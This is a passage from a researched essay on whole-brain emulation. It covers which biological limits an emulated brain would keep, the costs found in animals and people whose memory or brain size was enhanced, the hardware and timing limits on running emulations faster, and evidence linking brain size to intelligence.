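With w_E = 4 and w_I = 3.5, activity is twice the input. Raising w_E by 10 per cent makes activity ten times the input, and raising it by 12.5 per cent makes activity grow without limit. A real cortex can compensate in ways this model leaves out, but epilepsy shows that the balance can fail.

Karbowski argues that the dimensions of the brain's smallest blood vessels cap its energy use. An emulation without this cap might have more violent seizures than a living brain, but they would kill simulated cells only if the model included the chemistry by which overactive neurons die.

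New memories can overwrite old ones because they share synapses. In the network that John Hopfield described in 1982, N neurons can store about 0.14N random patterns before recall breaks down. Real memory is more complicated, but adding neurons to an emulation can reduce the overlap between memories. Some overlap is useful, because it lets a person apply what they know about one dog to another.

Wiring takes up no space on a computer, so an engineer could give each emulated neuron many more connections, but this would not supply any more experience to train them with. Experience is already scarce for the connections a biological brain has. Karbowski's figures of 20 billion neurons in the human cortex and 30,000 synapses per neuron imply about 600 trillion synapses. Twenty years contain about 630 million seconds, so experience alone would have to set nearly a million synapses per second to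 set them all in that time. Genes and local rules must therefore help set them.

Distant areas must also coordinate, even if signals between them arrive instantly. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex, a small group of neurons that works as a unit, connects to about a thousand others, and that a signal typically takes two steps to get from one module to another. With a thousand connections each, a module can reach at most a million others in two steps. To reach ten times as many, each module would need about 3,200 connections. The alternative is to add a third step, which creates one more place where the message can change or get lost. Faster hardware shortens each step but does not determine which modules should receive signals from which others.

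### Circuits built around old limits

Some parts of the brain would keep working as if a limit were still there. An emulation needs no food, but its hypothalamus would still generate hunger unless the simulated body sent it the signals that normally follow a meal.

Delays are harder to deal with because circuits learned with them in place. Suppose a signal from neuron A takes 15 milliseconds to travel down a long axon and then makes a cell fire. A signal from neuron B reaches the same cell 5 milliseconds before it fires, so the synapse from B strengthens under spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If an engineer removes A's delay, the cell fires 15 milliseconds earlier. B's signal then arrives 10 milliseconds after the cell fires, and the synapse from B weakens. Speeding up every process by the same factor avoids this problem within the brain because it preserves the order of events.

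Comparisons between species suggest that timing matters. *The brain timewise* reports that most brain rhythms keep similar frequencies in mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of 17,000, whereas heart rate and breathing slow down in larger animals. The properties of neurons and the speed at which muscles contract may fix these frequencies. One exception is the theta rhythm, which is important for memory and slows from about 5 to 12 cycles a second in rats and mice to 3 to 7 in cats and primates. *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation* describes an even slower rhythm in people, of about 2 cycles a second, which accompanies learning and also appears during REM sleep. The timing of some circuits evidently changed as brains grew, but this happened over many generations, during which the rest of the brain could adapt.

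Sleep shows why engineers need to distinguish a brain's limits from its functions. An emulation would not need sleep to save energy or to clear waste from tissue, since a simulation produces waste only if someone programs it to. But sleep probably also helps to stabilise memories, and some researchers think it weakens synapses that have grown too strong during the day. A computer would not do those jobs automatically.

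Bostrom and colleagues describe the functions of sleep other than saving energy as "poorly understood", so they are cautious about drugs that keep people awake. The same caution applies to emulations. An engineer could switch off the circuits that make an emulation sleepy, and it might do very well on tests that afternoon. But if sleep maintains its synapses, its memory and learning could deteriorate over the following days. It would be safer to let the emulation sleep and run it faster while it does. At eight times normal speed, eight hours of sleep would take one hour.

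The last column of this table gives predictions.

| Limit | What it held down | Status on a computer | Expected side effect of exceeding the evolved value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Number of neurons and their firing rates | Gone, if the operator can pay for power | Higher firing rates could make activity unstable |
| Birth | Size of the newborn brain | Gone | None from birth itself |
| Skull volume | Total size of the brain and its wiring | Gone | Added tissue may be hard to integrate |
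| Heat | Possibly size and activity | Gone for simulated tissue; hardware needs cooling | None, if simulated temperature stays constant |
| Conduction delay | Speed of communication in large brains | Gone in simulated time | Signals arrive in the wrong order if only some delays change |
| Long childhood | Time available for growth and learning | Growth is no longer a limit; learning still is | New neurons add noise until they are trained |
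| Balance of excitation and inhibition | Strength of excitatory connections | Remains | Runaway activity and seizures |
| Interference between memories | Learning rate and number of memories | Remains, though more neurons can help | Old memories fade or blend |
| Experience | Number of connections a brain can train | Remains | Many connections stay untrained or learn accidental patterns |
| Coordination | Number of areas that can work together | Remains, even with instant signals | Areas work at cross purposes |
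| Need for sleep | Hours awake | Energy saving no longer matters; other functions probably do | Memory and learning get worse over several days |

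## What single-factor boosts have cost animals and people

Biologists have bred insects for better learning and fish for bigger brains, and geneticists have improved the memory of mice by altering one gene at a time. The experiments that also looked for harm are the most direct tests so far of whether easy gains have hidden side effects. Their results matter for emulations only if the same harm would occur in a brain running on a computer.

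### Insects bred or trained to remember

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies lay eggs on two kinds of food, one laced with bitter quinine. They later removed the quinine and bred mainly from flies that still avoided the food that had been bitter. Within about 20 generations, the flies learned much better than unselected ones, but their larvae competed less well with other larvae.

Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that adult flies from populations bred for learning also lived 15 per cent shorter on average than unselected ones. They then tested flies that other breeders had selected for long life. When young, these flies learned almost 40 per cent less well than their controls, although the gap disappeared with age. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the link appeared in both directions.

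Other expected drawbacks did not appear. The flies bred for learning were as likely as the controls to reach adulthood, developed as quickly, and resisted drying out equally well. In *No trade-off between learning ability and parasitoid resistance in Drosophila melanogaster*, Kolss, Kraaijeveld and colleagues exposed larvae from both groups to wasps that lay eggs inside them. The larvae bred for learning smothered about 60 per cent of the wasp eggs, and the controls about 54 per cent. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes a large loss of resistance unlikely.

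Forming a long-term memory can itself also reduce a fly's survival. Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, trained ordinary flies to associate a smell with a shock. Flies that rest between training sessions form a long-term memory, which requires new proteins, while flies that train without rests form a less stable memory that does not. Without food or water, the flies with long-term memories died about four hours earlier than untrained flies, a 19 per cent reduction in survival time according to Fagan (2005). The flies that had trained without rests survived as long as the controls.

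Plaçais and Preat showed in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory* that starving flies normally stop forming this kind of long-term memory. The slow rhythm of two pairs of dopamine neurons triggers the memory, and these neurons go quiet when a fly starves. Activating a small group of neurons that included these pairs during training restored the memory but cut survival by about 30 per cent, with 36 flies per group. Activating the same group without training did not affect survival, so the memory must have caused the earlier deaths.

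An emulation would not be harmed in this way, but it might inherit the mechanism that limits memory formation during starvation. Plaçais and Preat suggest that mammals may have a similar mechanism. If people do, an emulation whose simulated body signals starvation might form fewer lasting memories, however much power its computer has.

The energy used by memory is harder to detect in other insects. In *No detectable evidence for metabolic costs of long-term memory formation in honeybees*, Watrobska, Codd and colleagues (2026) trained bees to associate a smell with sugar. Over the next 20 hours, the 82 trained bees drank more sugar solution than the 79 controls. But the controls had never entered the training apparatus, so some of the extra appetite could have come from that experience rather than from memory. A second experiment measured the carbon dioxide produced by groups of five bees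 up to three days after training and found no increase. Any rise in metabolism due to memory was too small for this method to detect.

Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, bred parasitic wasps for fast learning. After ten generations, the wasps' memory score had risen from 23 to 34, where zero means no learning and 100 is perfect. The selected wasps died at 1.22 times the rate of the controls, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.88 to 1.69, so the result is compatible with either no effect on lifespan or a substantially shorter life.

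### Guppies with larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. Weighing a brain means killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first and then chose which offspring to keep. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* describes three separate stocks of 75 pairs, with one large-brained and one small-brained line bred from each stock. After two generations, brain size differed by 9 per cent. The large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 8 per cent in females and 20 per cent in males, and produced fewer offspring.

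They also aged faster. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept guppies from these lines in safe conditions and found that large-brained fish had lifespans 22 per cent shorter than small-brained ones. The study did not compare either group with ordinary guppies, so part of the gap could be because small brains lengthen life.

By the fifth generation, the lines differed by about 15 per cent in brain size and 12 per cent in the number of neurons. The benefits to the fish are less certain. Large-brained females did better in a test of learning about numbers, but the biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that this showed better learning in general. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended the claim in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, and Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) added in *A larger brain confers a benefit* that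 large-brained males learned a maze faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females on a task where the rewarded choice kept switching, and found no advantage to having a larger brain.

Smaller guts and earlier deaths seem to result from spending energy on the brain instead of the body, a trade-off that an emulation doesn't face. Another change in the guppies might not be related to energy. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014) reports that the large-brained fish had a more "proactive" temperament, although they hadn't been bred for it. In animals, "proactive" usually means bolder and quicker to explore. But breeding changes many genes at once, and some of them may affect both brain growth and stress hormones. An engineer who only added neurons wouldn't change the hormones,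 so temperament might not change either.

A change that harms an animal in one way can help it in another. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained female guppies survived better among predators. *The quick are the dead* reports that male worms bred for learning about smells had lower survival but sired more offspring. That study itself examined wild pheasants and found that birds that were slow to reverse a learned association lived longer.

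### Mice with one gene changed

The best-known case of a smarter mouse involves the NMDA receptor, a molecule that helps synapses detect that two events happened together. The receptor opens only if the sending neuron has released its signal and the receiving neuron is already active. It then lets in calcium, which starts the process that strengthens the synapse. Young animals have more of a version that contains a subunit called NR2B and stays open longer.

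In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra NR2B throughout the forebrain. The mice were better than their normal littermates at finding a hidden platform in a pool and at remembering where they had received a shock (Lee, 2014, *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*). Other work found the same gain in rats (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2009, *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*) and in old mice.

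The timing rule for synapses gives an idea of what extra NR2B might do. Suppose that keeping the receptor open for longer raises τ₊, the constant that sets how quickly the effect of a pair of spikes falls off as the gap between them grows. Raising τ₊ from 20 to 30 milliseconds increases the strengthening by

exp(5/20 − 5/30) ≈ 1.09

for spikes 5 milliseconds apart, and by

exp(40/20 − 40/30) ≈ 1.95

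for spikes 40 milliseconds apart. Closely timed spikes leave a mark 9 per cent stronger, while loosely timed ones leave a mark almost twice as strong. A brain with this setting would learn more from real connections and also more from near-coincidences.

The harm researchers found in the NR2B mice was greater pain. In 2001 Feng Wei, Min Zhuo and colleagues reported that the mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly than normal mice after an injury that caused inflammation. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that they were more sensitive to touch than normal mice one and three days after an injection of an irritant. The extra receptors were in two areas of cortex that process pain as well as in the areas that store memories. In animals without the added gene, inflammation raises NR2B in one of the two pain areas, and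 blocking the receptor there reduces the pain. So lasting pain seems to depend partly on the same strengthening of synapses that supports memory.

*Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain* suggests that NR2B's role in chronic pain helps explain why learning does not normally raise the level of NR2B. That would be an answer to the evolutionary optimality challenge, and the side effect would carry over to an emulated brain. But the operator of an emulation would have a remedy that the geneticists, who changed the whole forebrain, lacked. The operator could add receptors to the memory areas and leave the pain areas unchanged.

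Better memory does not always change pain in the same way. Mice with an overactive form of CREB, a protein that switches on genes needed for long-term memory, also remember better than normal mice. *Genetic enhancement of neuropathic and inflammatory pain by forebrain upregulation* found more pain in these mice in some conditions. In the last phase of one test with an irritant, however, seven of them licked the sore paw for an average of 141 seconds, compared with 339 seconds for six normal mice.

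Another frequent problem is inflexible memory. A mouse that has learned to fear a sound can later learn that the sound no longer signals a shock, a process called extinction. Mice with extra adenylyl cyclase 1, an enzyme involved in strengthening synapses, recognized objects better but were slower to extinguish fear. Blocking calcineurin, a molecule that limits plasticity, had a similar effect. Mice without a protein called FKBP12 had stronger fear memories but had trouble learning the new position of the platform in the pool after it was moved. They also preferred familiar objects to new ones and buried marbles more repetitively than normal mice.

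Lee describes three other mouse lines, including the NR2B mice, that were better at both learning fear and extinguishing it, so improving memory does not always reduce flexibility. This suggests that the tradeoff depends on which mechanism an engineer changes.

A more recent mutant shows the danger of upsetting the balance between excitation and inhibition. Glutamate, the main chemical that excites neurons, also strengthens the receptors that inhibit them, which limits the excitation. *Genetic inhibition of glutamate allosteric potentiation of GABAARs in mice* describes mice in which a mutation weakened this effect. They spent 68 per cent of their exploring time on a new object instead of a familiar one, compared with 57 per cent for normal mice, and they made fewer errors in a maze. But their brains were overexcitable and their behaviour was abnormal in other ways. An emulation with the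 same change would probably have the same problems.

### Evidence from people

A small experiment on brain stimulation found a tradeoff within one skill. In 2013 Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh had volunteers learn the values of made-up number symbols over six days while a weak current passed through electrodes on the scalp. Current over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, helped people learn the values but made them process the symbols less automatically. Current over the prefrontal cortex did the opposite. A test of learning speed alone would have missed the loss in the first group and the gain in the second.

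This looks like a computational trade-off, because brain stimulation does not use up a scarce supply of food. But the result depends heavily on how researchers apply the current. *Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence* (Cohen Kadosh, Soskic and colleagues, 2010) reported that stimulating the parietal lobes during similar training improved automatic processing when the current ran in one direction and impaired it when the current ran in the other. The 2013 finding is therefore a reason to test several parts of a skill, but only weak evidence that learning quickly must make a skill less automatic.

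For years, a British family seemed to provide a natural example of one mutation raising intelligence while causing blindness. Several members had an inherited disease that damaged their sight from early adulthood. Geneticists traced it to a variant of *RIMS1*, a gene that affects how neurons release their signals. In 2007 Sanjay Sisodiya and colleagues reported that affected members also had unusually high cognitive ability, especially verbal ability.

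The family's sight loss turned out to have a different cause. Martin-Gutierrez, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *Dominant Cone Rod Dystrophy, Previously Assigned to a Missense Variant in RIMS1*, sequenced the family again and found that all the affected members they could test carried a variant of another gene, *PROM1*, which was already known to cause this kind of sight loss. More than 1 in 5,000 Europeans carry the *RIMS1* variant, too many for it to reliably cause a rare form of blindness. The two variants are on different chromosomes and had been inherited together by chance. In the original analysis, the evidence for the wrong location was about 4,000 to 1, but geneticists search many families, so such coincidences sometimes happen.

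The family no longer supports the hidden-cost argument, and its cognitive gain is now in doubt too. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues think the *RIMS1* variant may still have raised the family's cognitive ability, but losing one's sight can itself improve memory and verbal skills. *Enhanced Learning and Memory in Patients with CRB1 Retinopathy* compared people with different inherited eye diseases, and even those whose disease didn't involve *CRB1* scored above the general population on verbal fluency and some memory tests.

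People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on almost any date in their adult lives. According to *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, they are no better than others at memorizing material in a laboratory, so the condition is not a general increase in memory. Many of them have symptoms that resemble obsessive-compulsive disorder. The systematic review *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* explains that these are difficult to interpret because they might be a side effect of never forgetting, but people who constantly go over their own past would also remember it better. In that case the obsessive habit would cause the superior memory rather than result from it.

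It is also unclear why people with exceptional autobiographical memory are not overwhelmed by their memories. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, propose that an unusually strong ability to suppress unwanted memories protects them. If that is right, an engineer who copied only the strong memory into an emulation would leave out the protection.

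The mnemonist Solomon Shereshevsky, whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for years, is often used as an example of what happens without forgetting. *Hyper memory, synaesthesia, savants Luria and Borges revisited* describes him as having severe difficulty with categories, abstraction and metaphor. It also argues that he had traits of autism, which might account for both the memory and the difficulty. His case alone therefore cannot show whether his memory caused the difficulty.

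### How often boosts cause harm

The only sizeable list of memory boosts comes from mice. Yong-Seok Lee and Alcino Silva reviewed mutant mice with improved memory in 2009, and Lee's 2014 review covers 47 such lines. Lee mentions harm in six of them: the NR2B mice, the three with inflexible memory or behaviour, and two that improved in the water maze but got worse at remembering where they had received a shock. Adding the CREB mice, whose pain Lee does not mention, brings the total to seven of the 47, or 15 per cent.

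That figure is probably too low, because Lee's table records which memory tests each line passed but not whether anyone looked for harm. If H is the true share of lines with a cost, and D is the chance that somebody ran the right test and detected it, then the observed share is H × D. With D at one third, an observed share of 15 per cent implies

H = 0.15 / 0.33 ≈ 45 per cent

Nobody knows the value of D, but it cannot be close to one. Behavioural experiments often use about a dozen mice per group, which is enough to detect a moderate harm of half a standard deviation only about one time in five. Harm that appears only late in life, or only when animals live in groups, would usually go unnoticed. Researchers have checked a few lines more carefully. Mice that lost the *Dicer1* gene in adulthood learned better and showed no neuron death, extra anxiety or movement problems for up to 14 weeks,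 but that is a small part of a mouse's life.

Publication bias can raise or lower the number of tradeoffs reported. A laboratory that has made a cleverer mouse has little reason to look for its weaknesses, and a success without drawbacks is easier to publish. Biologists who study tradeoffs have the opposite incentive, because they are hoping to find one. They also tend to measure many traits. With six independent traits and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. Liefting and colleagues ask researchers to report the tradeoffs they expected but did not find, because without those reports no one can tell which tradeoffs are common.

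The boosts are successes picked from many genetic changes, and Lee notes that altering a gene active in the brain usually makes memory worse. Even changes with the intended effect on synapses often fail. Lee lists 13 lines in which synapses in brain slices strengthened more readily than normal but memory did not improve, and 12 of them did worse on at least one test of learning or memory. An engineer who made an emulation's synapses strengthen more readily could easily get the same result.

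Biologists who study insects and fish usually measured lifespan, food and offspring, while those who study mice usually measured behaviour. This could explain why the harms they found were mostly metabolic in insects and fish and mostly computational in mice. The flies bred for learning may have lost other mental abilities that nobody tested. The mouse results are the more useful guide for an emulation, because all seven lines had problems with pain, memory or flexible behaviour, and more energy would probably not have prevented any of them.

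## Running an emulation faster

Running an emulation faster need not alter the brain, unlike the genetic changes that improved memory in mice. A computer calculates the state of every simulated neuron in small time steps, and a faster computer completes the same steps sooner.

### Why speed leaves the brain's settings alone

Let x be the complete state of the simulated brain, t the time inside the simulation, and I(t) the input from the senses. The equations have the general form

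dx/dt = f(x, I(t))

If s is the time outside and the simulation runs k times as fast, then t = ks and

dx/ds = k · f(x, I(ks))

Running an emulation k times faster multiplies every rate of change by k, so the brain passes through the same states in the same order and reaches each one in 1/k of the time. Learning doesn't change either, because the timing rule for synapses depends on Δt/τ₊, the gap between two spikes divided by a time constant. At 100 times normal speed, a 10-millisecond gap shrinks to 0.1 milliseconds of outside time and a 20-millisecond time constant shrinks to 0.2. The ratio is still one half, so the synapse strengthens by the same amount.

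The argument works only if the input speeds up too, which is why the second equation contains I(ks). A simulated body and room can run at the same speed as the brain. At 100 times normal speed, a simulated day would take 14.4 minutes of outside time, and the emulation would notice nothing unusual.

Researchers have tested this on a model, published in 2014, of all the neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortex, about 100,000 cells. Laboratories have competed to run it faster ever since, and *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. One machine ran the model 20 times slower than real time in 2018, and another ran it 20 times faster than real time in 2023. A result is meaningful only if its spike statistics match those of a reference run, so by that measure the 400-fold range of speeds made no difference.

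The test is not very strict, because the correlations between neurons stay the same even if a programmer replaces the individual strengths of the synapses with their average. A person's memories probably depend on those individual strengths, so the test could not show whether a fast machine had preserved them.

### A hundred times faster

In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) want faster simulations for studying learning and development, processes that take hours or days. For human emulations, the usual aim is to get research done sooner. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue that includes Anders Sandberg, discusses a plan to emulate AI safety researchers and "simply" run them faster.

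Such researchers would still have to work with people and equipment that run at normal speed. To an emulation running 100 times faster, a colleague's ten-second sentence would last nearly 17 minutes. The colleague's voice would drop from about 200 vibrations a second to two, which is too low to hear, so software would have to record the sentence and replay it faster. If an ethics committee met once a month, the emulation would wait about eight years between meetings.

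Computers also seem slower to a fast emulation. To one running at 100 times human speed, a program that takes ten minutes to run would seem to take almost 17 hours. The economist Robin Hanson predicted in the futurist magazine Extropy (1994) that fast emulations would therefore use computers less.

Robot bodies cause a similar problem. If a robot arm takes one second to reach a cup, an emulation running 100 times faster than a person experiences the movement as taking 100 seconds, although its brain learned to control an arm that responds almost at once. Hanson suggested proportionally smaller bodies, because small limbs can move back and forth faster. An emulation running 260 times faster than a person would have a body about 7 millimetres tall. A virtual body would avoid the problem, but it could not carry out a physical experiment.

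Distance limits conversation even between two fast emulations. Suppose that a reply feels natural if the signal takes no more than a tenth of a second, as the emulation experiences it, to go out and come back. At k times normal speed, the greatest distance between the speakers is

d = (300,000 km/s × 0.1 s) / 2k = 15,000 km / k

Two emulations running at 100 times normal speed must be within 150 kilometres of each other to talk without a noticeable delay, because signals between them cannot travel faster than light. The maximum distance is inversely proportional to their speed, which is consistent with the limit of 15 kilometres at 1,000 times normal speed that *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives.

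Waiting also limits how much work the extra speed can save. Imagine a project that takes 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and ten are waiting for cells to grow in a dish. At 100 times normal speed, the thinking takes 0.9 days, but the cells still take ten. The project is finished in 10.9 days, about nine times sooner. Even infinite speed could not make it more than ten times faster. If w is the share of the original time spent waiting, the overall gain is

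G = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

| Share of the task spent waiting | Gain at 5 times speed | Gain at 100 times speed | Gain at 1,000 times speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 4.8 | 50 | 91 |
| 10 per cent | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 50 per cent | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The ten days of waiting would feel like almost three years to the emulation. The operator could pause it until the cells were ready, but the project would take just as long. The emulation might make better use of the time by planning the experiments more carefully. If that halved the waiting, the project would take 5.9 days instead of 10.9.

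Hanson thought that very fast emulations might not be worth the cost of their hardware at first, because most of their co-workers would be ordinary people and most physical processes would be designed for human speeds. Extra speed would become more useful once there were communities of fast emulations.

### How fast the hardware could go

The largest brain models have run much slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons ran 578 times slower. The Fudan model of the whole brain ran 65 to 119 times slower, depending on how often its neurons fired.

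*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model with 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses, which ran on 11.2 million processor cores. Its synapses never change, and the program chooses them at random within limits set by brain scans. The program can therefore recompute a synapse from a formula whenever a spike has to cross it, instead of storing it. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original. An emulation could not save memory this way, because its synapses hold what one particular person has learned.

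Storing the brain's synapses would take roughly 3.4 petabytes, assuming there are 170 trillion of them and each needs 20 bytes to record its strength, target and recent activity. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation would need about 42,500 H100s. About 20,000 would be enough if engineers could leave out the weakest half of the synapses, but nobody has shown that this would be harmless. At $2 an hour each, those 20,000 would cost about $40,000 an hour, far more than a human expert or an AI system.

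The same design limits the speed. Each of the 20,000 processors handles about 4.3 million neurons. Simulations typically update each neuron every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. If a neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, one update takes about 345 arithmetic operations. An H100 can do about 130 trillion of these a second at reduced precision, so each step takes at least

(4.3 million × 345) / 130 trillion ≈ 11 microseconds

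At normal speed, the processor has 100 microseconds for each step, and updating the neurons takes 11 of them. At five times normal speed it has 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for updating synapses and exchanging spikes with other processors. At ten times normal speed it has only ten, which is too few even for the neurons. This design's maximum speed is therefore roughly five times normal.

Below that ceiling, extra speed costs almost nothing, because the emulation needs all 20,000 processors for their memory however fast it runs. At five times normal speed, an hour of the emulation's own time costs about $8,000 instead of $40,000. Hanson expects the cost to be roughly proportional to speed because, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, a mind that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but the same amount of memory. The cost is proportional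 to speed only where computing is the larger expense, and in the H100 design memory is the larger expense until the emulation reaches the ceiling. To go faster still, engineers would have to spread the neurons over more processors, and the cost would then rise with speed much as Hanson expects.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. A simple integrate-and-fire neuron needs at most about four operations per step. If neurons that simple were good enough, the arithmetic would take a fraction of a microsecond, and communication would limit the speed instead. But Karbowski's figures imply about 600 trillion synapses in the cortex alone, which would require at least three and a half times as many processors.

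Communication becomes a serious problem at around 100 times normal speed, when each step lasts one microsecond. On the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop across the network. But most signals do not have to arrive by the next step, because axons have delays. The average delay in their model is about 76 steps, and the program uses that time to send spikes in advance. The shortest delay is only one step, so engineers would need to keep the most closely linked neurons on the same processor. They would also need more than 200,000 H100s for the arithmetic.

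Zanichelli and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about running emulations in real time. For neurons with five compartments, they estimate that a human emulation would need a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s. Updating synapses only when a spike arrives could reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude. But their estimates leave out long-term plasticity, so they apply only to a mind that cannot form new memories. They also find that every two years, processing power has tripled while the capacity of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. Over ten years, that is a 243-fold increase in processing power but only about a fivefold increase in link capacity. If this continues, communication between chips will increasingly determine how fast an emulation can run.

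Hanson expects much higher speeds. He assumes engineers will be able to make only minor changes to emulated minds but will run a typical one at 1,000 times human speed. He thinks the cost of running an emulation could stay proportional to its speed until it reaches about a million times human speed. His physical reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons fire, and the brain does most of its work in parallel.

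Some specialised hardware already runs small networks at such speeds. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) describes BrainScaleS-1, whose electrical circuits behave like neurons instead of calculating what neurons would do, and typically run 10,000 times faster than biology. One silicon wafer holds up to about 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses, so 170 trillion synapses would take about four million wafers. Its successor has an adjustable speed, set to 1,000 times that of biology in *Reproduction of AdEx dynamics on neuromorphic hardware* (2024), but only 512 neuron circuits.

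The speed of light limits how fast an emulation can run on any hardware. Wen and Chklovskii estimated that a signal takes about 20 milliseconds to cross the human cortex. At 1,000 times normal speed, the machine would have to deliver that signal within 20 microseconds, in which light travels six kilometres. At a million times, it would have 20 nanoseconds, in which light travels six metres. Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times therefore looks physically possible, but a million times would require a very compact machine.

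### Centuries of experience

An emulation would live through 50 years in a decade at five times normal speed, and a century every year at 100 times. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, so nobody knows what 300 years of experience would do to a human mind.

Hanson expects minds to become less flexible as they adapt to particular surroundings. He thinks that after a few centuries of their own time, emulations could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. In 1994 he was less definite, and thought that after a few hundred or a few thousand years they might go mad in some unknown way or just find it harder to learn.

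This is an argument by analogy with software and other complex systems. Old people tend to learn more slowly, partly because of disease and cell loss, which an emulation need not copy. But other causes could remain. New memories would still compete with old ones for synapses, and the update rules copied from a human brain might reduce plasticity with age. We can't tell from this whether the trouble would begin after 150 years or 1,500.

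An emulation running at normal speed would face the same difficulties after the same amount of experience. Running it faster brings them on sooner in calendar time and gives other people less time to notice. An error in the update rules that takes a month to affect behaviour at normal speed will do so in about seven hours at 100 times that speed. This is convenient for testers, but a supervisor who goes home for 16 hours will miss 67 days of the emulation's life.

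A fast emulation could also become very lonely. Hanson thought that an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. A fast emulation could slow down to talk to friends who live at normal speed, but it would still see them rarely. If it spent one hour a day at normal speed and the other 23 at 100 times that speed, it would experience 2,301 hours each day, so it would get one hour with its friends about every 96 days of its own time. For regular company, it would need other emulations running at a similar speed, each with its own hardware. Hanson expects emulations to gather at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, partly so that they can talk to one another.

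One remedy for ageing is to go back to a younger copy. An operator might run an emulation from the age of 40 to 90 and then start again from a copy saved at 40. At 100 times normal speed, this would happen every six months. The restored emulation would learn as quickly as it first did at 40, but it would have lost 50 years of skills, friendships and memories. It could read the older emulation's notes, but it would have to practise the skills again.

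At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing one complete copy of 3.4 petabytes would cost about $68,000 a month. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford a new copy at least every five minutes of their own time. At present prices, that would be realistic only if each new copy recorded just the changes since the last one.

After restoring the younger copy, the operator must decide what to do with the 90-year-old. The operator could delete it, but it might well want to go on living. Hanson suggests letting it retire and run at a very slow speed, which he expects to be cheap. On the H100 design, a slow emulation would take up as much memory as a fast one, so retirement would be cheap only if the operator moved the emulation to slower, cheaper storage.

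## Adding cortical neurons

Running an emulation faster gives it more time to think but does not improve the thinking itself. An engineer could try to improve the thinking by adding cortex, which in an emulation is not limited by food supply or skull size. People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests, which is some reason to expect a benefit.

### What brain size predicts

A correlation of 0 would mean that brain size didn't help predict a person's test score, and 1 would mean that it predicted the score perfectly. An early MRI study, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 in 20 men. Larger studies have found much weaker links. Michael McDaniel pooled results from 1,530 people in 2005 and got 0.33. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues got 0.24 from 6,778 people in 2015. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and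 colleagues (2022) pooled results from more than 26,000 people and got 0.24 again. They also tried hundreds of defensible ways of analysing the data, and most gave a figure in the mid-0.20s.

Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates argued in 2017 that poor intelligence tests understate the link with brain volume, and that the correlation is about 0.40 when the tests are good. But Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of only 0.19 in 13,608 members of UK Biobank, and *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* found 0.276 in a larger sample from the same project. Any figure from 0.2 to 0.4 is defensible, but the lower half of the range has better support. At 0.24, differences in brain volume account for about 6 per cent of the differences in IQ.

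Part of the link between brain size and intelligence is probably causal. Lee and Morris (2025) report that even among siblings, the one with the larger brain tends to have the higher IQ, so differences between families cannot fully explain the link. They also describe a genetic test of whether brain size affects intelligence. If it does, gene variants that enlarge the brain should usually raise intelligence too, but variants that raise intelligence need not enlarge the brain. The results of Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, fit this pattern. All 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume shifted IQ and brain volume in the same direction, compared with only 151 of 243 variants chosen for their link to intelligence.

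Larger genetic studies have since found a weaker pattern. Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* finds evidence of effects in both directions, so higher ability may also lead to a larger brain.

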